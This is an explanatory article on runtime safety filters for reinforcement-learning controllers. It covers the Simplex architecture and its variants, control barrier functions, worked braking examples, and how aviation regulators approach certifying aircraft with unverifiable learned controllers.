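# Keeping or removing a safety filter after training a reinforcement learning policy

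## What a safety filter does in training and in use

A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes, and passes, alters or replaces it before the machine carries it out. Aerospace engineers use the term *runtime assurance* for using a monitor and a fallback in this way to keep a system safe when its controller has not been fully verified. The controller may be a human pilot or conventional software, but increasingly it is a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error. The filter can then run during training, during use, or both, and engineers who rely on one during training sometimes remove it afterward.

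### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a learned rule that turns what the system observes into a proposed action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard training loop. The policy receives an observation, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and proposes an action, such as a throttle setting. The environment, real or simulated, moves to its next state. The training program scores the step with a single number, the reward, and supplies the next observation. The learning algorithm uses many such samples to adjust the network so that its actions earn more total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

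Nothing in the training loop prevents a bad action. A crash lowers the total reward only after it happens, so the algorithm learns to avoid crashes by experiencing them. Crashes in a simulator do little harm, but a robot arm learning on a factory floor could damage itself or hurt people nearby, so most training takes place in simulation. No simulator matches the world exactly, so a policy moved to real hardware can face situations unlike those it was trained on. It can behave badly in these *out of distribution* situations even if it behaved well throughout its training situations.

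### Two jobs and four combinations

A safety filter can prevent accidents both while the policy explores during training and after it is deployed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual parts of a filter. A *runtime monitor* detects danger while the system is running. A *fallback controller*, which is simpler than the policy and trusted to keep the system safe, takes over when the monitor detects danger. An *intervention* is any occasion on which the filter changes or replaces an action the policy proposes.

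During training, an intervention by the filter changes the data the policy learns from. If the policy proposes full throttle and the filter brakes instead, the next observation and reward result from the braking. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the filter as part of the policy's environment. The result is the *filtered environment*, in which every action passes through the filter before it takes effect.

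With two jobs and a switch for each, there are four combinations.

| Filter in training | Filter in use | While the policy learns | Once it is deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Failures can happen | The policy acts alone |
| Off | On | Failures can happen | The filter corrects a policy trained without it |
| On | Off | The filter blocks failures | The policy acts alone, without the corrections it trained with |
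| On | On | The filter blocks failures | The policy acts in the same filtered environment as before |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses no safety filter in training or in use. Designers can still subtract reward for dangerous behaviour, but the right penalty size is hard to find, and as Hobbs and colleagues note, a penalty does not guarantee safety in operation.

A filter applied only at deployment can work with almost any controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own programs on its swarm of small robots, treats each submitted program as a black box and filters its commands so that the robots do not collide. The drawback is that the system can oscillate if the controller repeatedly issues unsafe commands. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller with no information about its filter kept proposing the same unsafe action, and the system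 oscillated between that proposal and the filter's override.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used the third combination in *CBF-RL*. They filtered a humanoid robot's policy during simulated training, then ran the robot without the filter. This approach risks *dependence*, where a policy is safe or successful only while its filter is on. Dependence can arise because the filter corrects the policy's mistakes throughout training. Hamilton and colleagues consider it a standing risk of training with a filter, and they evaluated every policy both with its filter and without.

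Oh and colleagues recommend leaving the filter on during both training and use, and recent robotics work has done the same. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keep the filter they trained with because their policies have learned to avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through the filter and deploys the two together, with no safety term in the task reward.

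### The safe set: a car approaching a barrier

A filter that waited for a rule to be broken would act too late. Take a car heading straight for a barrier. Its distance from the barrier is d, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. Under full braking it stops after v/b seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b). It can stop in time if

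v²/(2b) ≤ d.

With b = 5 m/s² and d = 40 m, the limit is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. At 25 m/s the car would need 62.5 m to stop. It has not yet broken the rule against touching the barrier, but neither the driver nor the software can prevent the crash.

The *safe set* contains the states from which the system can always avoid failure using the actions available to it. For the car, these are all the pairs of distance and speed that satisfy the inequality. A filter has to keep the system inside the safe set, which is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same problem with a braking limit of one unit and get the same rule.

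A *valid filter* keeps the system in a safe set whatever the policy proposes, under the filter's stated assumptions. Much of the appeal is that this guarantee requires no analysis of the neural network. A valid filter can still restrict the system more than safety requires, for example by holding the car to walking pace. A *permissive filter* intervenes only when it must, which for the car means only when the proposed action would take it over the stopping limit.

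Permissiveness is hard to achieve on complicated machines. The car has only two state variables and a one-line formula. For larger systems, the standard way to compute the whole safe set divides the states into a grid, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers often settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, so the filter blocks some harmless actions. Alternatively, the filter can avoid storing a large set by simulating the fallback controller from the state that the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if the simulated machine reaches a known resting condition without harm. For the car, the filter would simulate braking to a halt. This method shifts computation from the design stage to the onboard computer, and the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead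 it runs.

### Switching and minimal correction

When a proposed action fails the check, filters commonly respond in one of two ways. Some switch to the fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture, where the policy keeps control while its next step stays in the safe set and the fallback acts otherwise. Other filters send the machine the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

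The second kind often uses a *control barrier function*, a function that is positive inside a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge. For the car a natural choice is the spare distance,

h = d − v²/(2b),

the number of metres that would remain after an emergency stop. The filter requires that h shrink no faster than some fixed rate α times h itself, so the closer the car comes to the limit, the more slowly it may use up what is left. If the car accelerates at a, with braking counted as negative, its spare distance shrinks at v(1 + a/b) metres per second. The condition is therefore

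v(1 + a/b) ≤ αh.

If the car is 40 m from the barrier and moving at 16 m/s, an emergency stop would take 25.6 m and leave 14.4 m to spare. With α equal to 1 per second, the condition then requires the car to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter replaces it with braking at 0.5 m/s².

A switching filter in the same state would not intervene yet, because the car can still stop. It would let the policy accelerate for roughly another ten metres, to about 17 m/s, and then brake fully. This makes it the more permissive of the two filters, but also the rougher. As the car slows, the same check may allow the throttle at one step and block it at the next, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and uncomfortable passengers among its consequences. Designers can reduce chatter by keeping the fallback active until a separate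 release condition holds.

Minimal correction gives smoother control but needs more computation, typically because it solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. The designer must also choose the constant α. A small value makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large one makes it intervene late and sharply. The method still needs a fallback, since the optimisation may find no permitted action near the edge of the safe set, as Gao and colleagues warn. The right fallback depends on the machine. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and may circle instead, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall.

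### What every guarantee assumes

The proofs behind all these designs concern a model of the machine, and they carry over to the machine itself only on certain conditions.

The filter's model has to be correct, or wrong by no more than a known margin. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 80 m, and a filter built for 5 m/s² will allow a speed at which the car can't stop in time. The sensor data has to be accurate and recent. With a delay of half a second between measurement and braking, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m before it starts to slow, and the highest safe speed 40 m from the barrier falls to about 17.7 m/s, even with braking at 5 m/s². The machine also needs enough control authority, meaning that its brakes, motors or control surfaces can deliver the action the filter relies on. Finally, it has to start inside the safe set. If the filter is switched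 on when the car is already doing 25 m/s at that distance, it can reduce the speed of the impact but can't prevent it.

Designers can allow for bounded errors by assuming weak brakes and pessimistic distances. Each allowance shrinks the safe set and makes the filter more cautious. The filters in *Turning Safety into Competence* and *FAITH* use neural networks trained on experience to judge safety. Such a filter suits machines too complex for hand-derived formulas, but it is valid only as far as the learned judgement is correct.

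### The case for keeping the filter and the case for removing it

The first reason to keep the filter after training is its guarantee. Standard training lowers the average number of violations, but a policy with a low average can still fail disastrously on a particular run. A valid filter prevents violations on every run where its assumptions hold, including in situations that training left out. Gao and colleagues give slipping objects, people walking into the workspace and failing sensors as examples, and conclude that runtime protection remains necessary however carefully the policy was trained. Their argument is strongest for the first two, because a failing sensor can mislead the filter as easily as the policy if both depend on it.

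The other main reason to use a filter is certification. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Tests alone cannot show that a neural network meets that standard. Gao and colleagues give a standard statistical rule that n independent trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After fifty trials without a failure, the rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Showing a rate of one in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. A filter offers a way round this problem because it is usually simpler than the policy and engineers can verify it separately. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the filter gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat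 it when they change the policy. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

One reason to remove a safety filter after training is that it adds latency and computation. The filter must finish its check within every control cycle, on the machine's own processor. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for taking the filter off their humanoid, which has limited onboard computing and a fast control loop. They also cite sensor noise. A filter acts on an estimate of the machine's state, and a bad estimate can trigger an unnecessary correction or suppress a needed one. But removing the filter leaves the policy with the same noisy sensors, so noise is a reason for removal only if training has made the policy more tolerant of it than the filter is. This should be tested on each machine.

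A safety filter can also make the machine overcautious. If the filter is built around a small safe set, with generous margins for error, it blocks actions that would have been safe and useful. Oh and colleagues dispute that filtering must reduce performance, but their result assumes a filter that never intervenes unnecessarily. Where people share the controls, needless interventions can lead them to stop using the filter. During the development of an automatic system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

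Engineers must also build, test and maintain the filter, which has its own faults and security vulnerabilities. Hobbs and colleagues advocate the method but advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

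## The Simplex architecture: a verified fallback that stays

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one and keeps both running for the life of the machine. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it in the 1990s so that factories and defence systems could install new control software without shutting down. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The plant never adopted the improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

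Critical systems usually guarded against faults by running copies of one program on several computers and using the majority's output. But if engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted the new program, however good it was. If they upgraded the majority, a bug could bring down the system. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox, and they avoided it by not requiring the controllers to agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both meet the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive.

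In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a moving cart, while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs. Their changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

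*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. There may be no way to tell whether a control command is correct, but the system can execute it safely if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

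### One switch, worked through

Simplex has three parts. The *advanced controller*, which is the policy in a learned system, does the task. The *baseline controller* is the fallback. The *decision module* combines the runtime monitor with the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback does not need to match the policy's abilities, as long as it can keep the system safe or restore safety.

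The decision module relies on a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which this fallback is certain to keep the machine safe. The region can be smaller than the safe set, since another controller might keep the machine safe from states where the fallback could not. The two sets are the same for the car approaching a barrier, whose fallback is full braking.

At each control step, the module predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, and switches to the fallback if that state lies outside the recoverable region. Suppose the car is 35 m from the barrier, is moving at 18 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s², and each control step lasts half a second. The policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

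- After half a second the car would have travelled 9.25 m and reached 19 m/s.
- It would then be 25.75 m from the barrier and need 36.1 m to stop.
- If the fallback brakes now, the car stops in 32.4 m, with 2.6 m to spare.

The module therefore rejects the request, and the fallback brakes. A check of the current state alone would have allowed the request, because the car can still stop, but by the next check it would have been too late to stop. Holding a steady speed would also fail the test. To keep control at this step, the policy would have to brake at about 3.5 m/s² or harder.

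Engineers have to work out the switching rule separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out for systems that use deep learning. The module can simulate a single step if the machine's behaviour is predictable, but if it is uncertain, the module has to compute every state the machine might reach and confirm that all are recoverable.

### Why the proof survives a new policy

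The safety argument is an induction over control steps. Let R be the recoverable region, s the current state, f(s, a) the state that follows when the machine takes action a, and β(s) the fallback's action in state s. Before the machine runs, engineers must establish that R contains no failure states and that whenever s is in R, f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some step, and the policy proposes action a. If f(s, a) is in R, the module allows the action, and the next state is in R.
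3. If f(s, a) is outside R, the module applies β(s) instead. By the second fact, the next state is again in R.

The machine therefore stays in R at every step and never fails. The proof does not depend on how the policy chose its action, so it still holds if engineers retrain the network, replace it or hand the controls to a person, as long as the fallback, the decision module and the machine stay the same.

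The proof assumes the policy can affect the machine only through its proposed actions. But a faulty program can also corrupt another program's memory or use so much processor time that the fallback runs late. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that the policy's faults cannot corrupt the fallback and that the fallback always runs on time. As one solution, the 1995 design gave the safety controller a higher priority on the processor.

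The proof gives the same guarantee for a policy that has never needed the fallback as for one that needs it every minute, and in both cases the guarantee ends when engineers remove the decision module. Sha and colleagues nevertheless expected engineers to relax some runtime checks as a new component proved reliable, because the checks could reduce performance. That decision requires evidence about the component, which the proof does not provide.

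### Handing control back

In early versions of Simplex, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. This makes sense when the advanced controller is an upgrade that has just shown a bug, but a robot that needs a person after every intervention will finish few tasks.

Returning control as soon as a request passes the test leads to chatter, or rapid switching between the policy and the fallback. Suppose the car's policy requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² at every step. The fallback brakes for three seconds, until the car is 3.5 m from the barrier and moving at 3 m/s. The same request now passes, because half a second later the car would have 1.75 m left and need 1.6 m to stop. The next request fails, and the fallback takes over again.

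*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter condition for returning control to the policy than for letting the policy keep it. One version simulates the policy for several steps, ten in two of the experiments, and returns control only if the policy would not trigger another switch in that time. A simpler version, used for a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles, requires a minimum distance from danger. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the rover would come within 0.41 m of an obstacle, but the policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. This rules out another switch for at least four control steps.

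The fallback must also be able to reach a state that satisfies the return condition. If a car's fallback could only brake, the car would stay in front of the barrier. The rover's fallback stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until it is clear.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after an intervention

Returning control does little good if the policy then repeats its mistake. Phan and colleagues added an *adaptation module*, which retrains the network while the fallback is in charge. The network keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. Instead, the module simulates one step of each proposal, assigns a large penalty if the action would have triggered a switch to the fallback and the ordinary task reward otherwise, and updates the network. The researchers preferred this to training the network on the fallback's actions, which could have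 taught it the fallback's poorer performance.

They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback intervened in 456 of the runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested successive versions of the network alone, from the same 1,000 starting points, and stopped a run whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable action.

| Network tested | Runs stopped for an unrecoverable action | Runs out of time | Runs reaching the target |
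|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of ordinary training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Phan and colleagues say retraining worked better than ordinary training because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary and states the rover had visited, while ordinary training restarted from random positions. The result supports keeping the filter, because its interventions supplied useful training data and the improved network still needed the fallback in 8 of 1,000 runs. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the rover would perform at a new site.

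Retraining removed every unrecoverable action from the test runs in two other simulations, a pendulum and an artificial pancreas that doses insulin. The researchers had deliberately under-trained both networks, so there was plenty of room for improvement. By the rule of three (3/n), 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

The same researchers used the pendulum to compare two ways of training with a fallback. In one, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable proposal, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the unrecoverable proposal itself, with a penalty, and the fallback then brought the run to a safe end. After a million training steps, the policies trained with replacement proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, typically within the first 15 or so of 500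 steps, while the policies trained with the penalty never proposed one.

The policies clearly depended on the filter, because they had never experienced a bad consequence of the actions they proposed. The experiment does not show that every filter used in training has this effect. The two methods differed both in the penalty and in which action the algorithm learned from, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

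### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the fallback

The induction requires a verified fallback with a known recoverable region, and both can be hard to obtain. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues complain in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that many papers assume both, and therefore assume the guarantee. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead allow the fallback to be unverified, or even wrong, and check each of its plans while the machine runs.

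The decision module always stores one backup plan, a sequence of commands it has already found to be permanently safe. At each step the policy proposes a command, and the fallback builds a new plan that begins with that command. The module simulates the whole plan. If the plan keeps the machine safe and ends in a state the machine can hold indefinitely, such as standing still, the module replaces the stored plan with the new one and executes its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the stored plan.

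For the car, the new plan is to accelerate for half a second and then brake. The simulation ends in a collision, so the module rejects the new plan and follows the stored plan to brake now. By induction, the stored plan is always safe, because it is safe at the start and the module only replaces it with another safe plan. The machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers produce.

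A module that rejected every new plan would be just as safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the policy keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real fallbacks and checkers don't fully meet the last two conditions, and each failure causes unnecessary interventions.

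Their first case study simulated robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. With twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, yet all the robots reached their targets. The robots never came closer together than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. In a seven-robot version with sensor errors or outside disturbances of limited size, computing all the positions the robots might reach took about two milliseconds or less on a laptop.

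The second study used a detailed flight model of the F-16. Its fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered encounters between two aircraft, but this study used it with more. When three aircraft flew towards the same point, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest pair passed at 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft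 flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

These results show that an unreliable fallback can still supply safe plans if something checks them. With the half-foot margin, safety depends heavily on the accuracy of the flight model, which was exact here because the same model simulated the aircraft and predicted their paths. Computing speed also limits how far ahead the check can look. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor checking fifteen in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code or more processors would extend that. If a check still ran late, the aircraft would stay safe on their stored plans but make less progress towards their destinations.

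### Where the argument can fail

Like any filter's guarantee, the induction depends on an accurate model. If worn brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the car in the worked example needs 36 m to stop and hits the barrier. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) allows for physical damage that can invalidate the original design. It adds a second monitor, which estimates how far the machine's behaviour has drifted from the model, and switches to the fallback when the drift passes a threshold. It also replaces the ordinary fallback with one that can tolerate the drift. The new guarantee covers only damage whose effects stay within known bounds, and it assumes that the sensors and actuators still work.

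Shared sensors are another weak point. If a fault makes the 35 m gap read as 46 m, the module approves the acceleration, and half a second later the car can no longer stop in time. Computing all the possible states allows for errors of limited size, but a failed sensor can be wrong by any amount. The F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground monitors its supporting subsystems and will not start a recovery if one has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Disabling the filter is reasonable when a pilot can fly the aircraft, but a machine without a pilot needs an independent sensor or a fallback that works without the failed one.

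Some fallbacks are safe only for a while. The artificial pancreas can't remove insulin from the body, so its fallback switches off the pump. Phan and colleagues define its recoverable region entirely by the danger of low blood sugar, and the proof is sound within that definition. But a patient with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, and with the pump off, blood sugar eventually rises past the upper safe limit. Protection against high blood sugar therefore depends on the policy getting control back. Phan and colleagues describe the choice of return condition as having no effect on safety, which is true only for low blood sugar.

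An aircraft that circles as its fallback has the same problem, because it will run out of fuel. Designers can address this by including the limited resource in the definition of safety. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a spacecraft by treating its remaining fuel as part of its state. As the resting condition, they choose a natural orbit around its target, which takes no thrust to maintain. Where no such condition exists, the fallback is only temporary, and designers must state in the safety case who or what will take over before it ends.

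The remaining weakness is overcaution, which results from safety margins and from proofs that cover only part of the true recoverable region. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven region during operation. When the policy tries to enter a state outside it, their system attempts to prove that the fallback could recover from there. If the proof succeeds, the policy may use that state from then on.

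In a test on a simulated racing car, computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and each extension took less than a second. The car needed many new proofs on its first lap and about 40 per lap after that. Trying to prove larger areas at once reduced the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123 because more proofs failed.

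Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do the computationally intensive proofs in advance. They prepare recoverable regions for different operating conditions, and at run time the decision module assembles the region that fits the current conditions. The module can also choose among several fallbacks, so the policy keeps control wherever at least one of them could recover the system. They tested the design on a physical wheeled robot whose policy had learned by imitating examples. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

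## Certifying aircraft whose controller cannot be verified

The Simplex proof holds for any policy if the monitor, the fallback and the aircraft behave as the engineers assumed. An aviation authority has to decide whether they will, and it requires that the most serious failures occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

### Why testing cannot reach the standard

Suppose a controller causes failures at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it flies T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers must fly long enough that a controller with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

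e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ (ln 20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

With λ at one in a billion, T is about three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would in principle restart the count, because the earlier hours tested a different controller.

Simulation is faster. A thousand processors, each simulating flight at 55 times real time as in the Black-Box Simplex study's F-16 model, would finish in about six years. But the result would apply only to the simulator. If the simulator left out a form of icing that causes one crash in ten million real flight hours, no amount of simulated flying would reveal that danger.

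Conventional flight software does not pass tests of this length either. Certifiers accept it largely because engineers write down requirements, trace them to the code, and review and test each part. This approach, called *design-time assurance*, suits neural networks badly because an inspector can't match a requirement such as "do not stall" to particular weights. Mathematical tools can prove some properties of some networks, but *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes these tools as immature and notes that the computation grows exponentially in the worst case.

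### Certifying the parts around the network

Aviation already relies on pilots, who are controllers that nobody can verify. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue depended on that system working, regardless of what the student did.

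ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, applies the same idea to software. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it wrote F3269 mainly for unmanned aircraft. The controller can be any function that has not been through accepted aerospace development, including a neural network, a part from the car industry or a program whose source code is unavailable. Four components surround it, and engineers must have enough evidence to trust each one:

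- An input manager checks incoming data, including whether independently measured quantities are consistent with each other.
- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the controller or the aircraft.
- A recovery function serves as the fallback.
- A switch sends the aircraft either the controller's commands or the fallback's.

The aircraft's safety assessment determines how rigorous the evidence for the monitor and fallback must be. If they are the only things that can prevent a bad command from causing a fatal crash, engineers have to develop them to a very high standard. They protect the aircraft only in conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can recover from it.

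The 2021 edition lets engineers upgrade the unverified controller after the aircraft is first certified, with minimal change to the approval. This is useful to anyone who expects to retrain a network often.

F3269 is a voluntary standard, so following it does not by itself earn an approval. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation by the avionics company Collins Aerospace, described the goal as a standard that would lead the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept monitors built to it as sufficient. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom worked for the FAA, explained the thinking behind the 2021 revision, but noted that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft whose controllers cannot be verified.

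### A filter measured against military criteria

Rowanhill and colleagues examined how well a filtered network would meet the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, the US Department of Defense's airworthiness handbook. Their filter uses control barrier functions to make minimal corrections. They cite earlier work that examined a Simplex switch and a simple adaptive controller against the same criteria.

The handbook implicitly assumes that an aircraft is safe if engineers verify the controller and the vehicle. If they also verify a filter, they can verify a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle. The network must still meet some requirements.

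The study covered the handbook's sections on system safety and on computer systems and software. The handbook's usual methods of showing compliance were good enough for most of the relevant criteria. Two criteria were difficult because nobody can check everything a complex network might do.

| Criterion | What it asks for | What the filter contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | An evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazardous events | Partial compliance, limited to hazards that the filter's constraints prevent |
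| 15.2.3 | A plan for verifying every function of the integrated system | Compliance through an argument about the filter, with no limitation listed |

A filter built only to prevent collisions does not stop the network from running the aircraft out of fuel, so engineers would have to deal with that hazard separately.

For both criteria, the researchers wrote an *assurance argument*, a tree of claims in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence. The main claim is that every command leaving the filter, if carried out correctly, keeps the aircraft within its constraints for as long as the filtered controller stays in charge. To support it, engineers must show that all commands pass through the filter, that the calculation finishes in time, and that the barrier functions are correct. They must also show that the filter can satisfy all the barrier functions at once, because two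 constraints could each be sound and still conflict. For example, avoiding a hill could require a climb while avoiding another aircraft requires a descent.

The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. The largest group is 11 proofs, equations and other mathematical analyses. The rest include eight analyses of simulation inputs, six expert or peer reviews and five sets of simulation results. To support the barrier functions, an applicant would need an authority's approval of the safety constraints, aircraft models checked against more detailed simulations, limits on disturbances such as wind, and known delays in the control system.

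The study supports a method of compliance but does not show that a particular aircraft complies. The system was an abstract design, and the researchers ran out of time for other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. They also say regulators and technical experts must vet any such argument.

### What regulators accept in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the more detailed position, in a March 2024 concept paper. According to EASA, developers who can't fully explain a learned component or assure its training can reduce the remaining risk by, for example, monitoring the component's output and recovering through a traditional backup. The backup does not make up for gaps in the aircraft's safety assessment or cybersecurity. The assessment may also require the backup to be independent of the learned component.

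Aviation software and hardware are graded by the harm their failure could cause, with levels A and B for the most severe cases. In the paper, EASA said it would initially accept only learned components with no items at those levels or their air-traffic equivalents. A network whose failure alone could destroy an aircraft would therefore be unacceptable. Adding an independent monitor and fallback could change the assessment, because the network's failure alone could no longer destroy the aircraft. But EASA ruled out lowering the level of any item inside the learned component, so any argument for a lower level would have to rest on the system around it.

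That guidance did not cover reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) released a draft in June 2026 that covers it, as well as "advanced automation", in which people may be remote or absent during the operation. The comment period closed on 12 August.

The binding rules are further behind. EASA's first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that, as a general principle, the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. By that principle, a network with a reliable safety filter should need less evidence than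 one without, though the agency has not said how much less.

Industry and regulators are also waiting for a joint technical standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025. At the time, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, *WG-114* (EUROCAE), now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard leaves out for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027, so developers of learned flight controllers may get the standard before they know how far it applies to them.

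In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The reviews may bring the two agencies' methods closer together, but they do not establish what evidence an applicant needs to provide for a filtered network.

### NASA's runway centreline tracker

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines a NASA research system that taxis an unmanned aircraft along the middle of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple conventional controller then steers. The learned part handles perception and is not a reinforcement learning policy, but the certification problem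 is the same, because a wrong estimate can make the controller steer the aircraft off the runway.

The researchers tested two networks in a flight simulator. The first was better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The second was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt. Based on these results, the runtime monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt on one of those parts. If neither network is good enough for the conditions, it switches to a more limited conventional fallback.

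Under F3269, the monitor hands control to a trusted fallback, whereas NASA's design first switches to another unverified network. Trying a second network keeps performance higher, but makes the safety argument depend on the map of conditions in which each network works. To estimate that map, He and Schumann used statistics from simulated runs. Even if engineers certified that the monitor's code checks the map's boundaries correctly, the system could still be unsafe because a boundary is in the wrong place.

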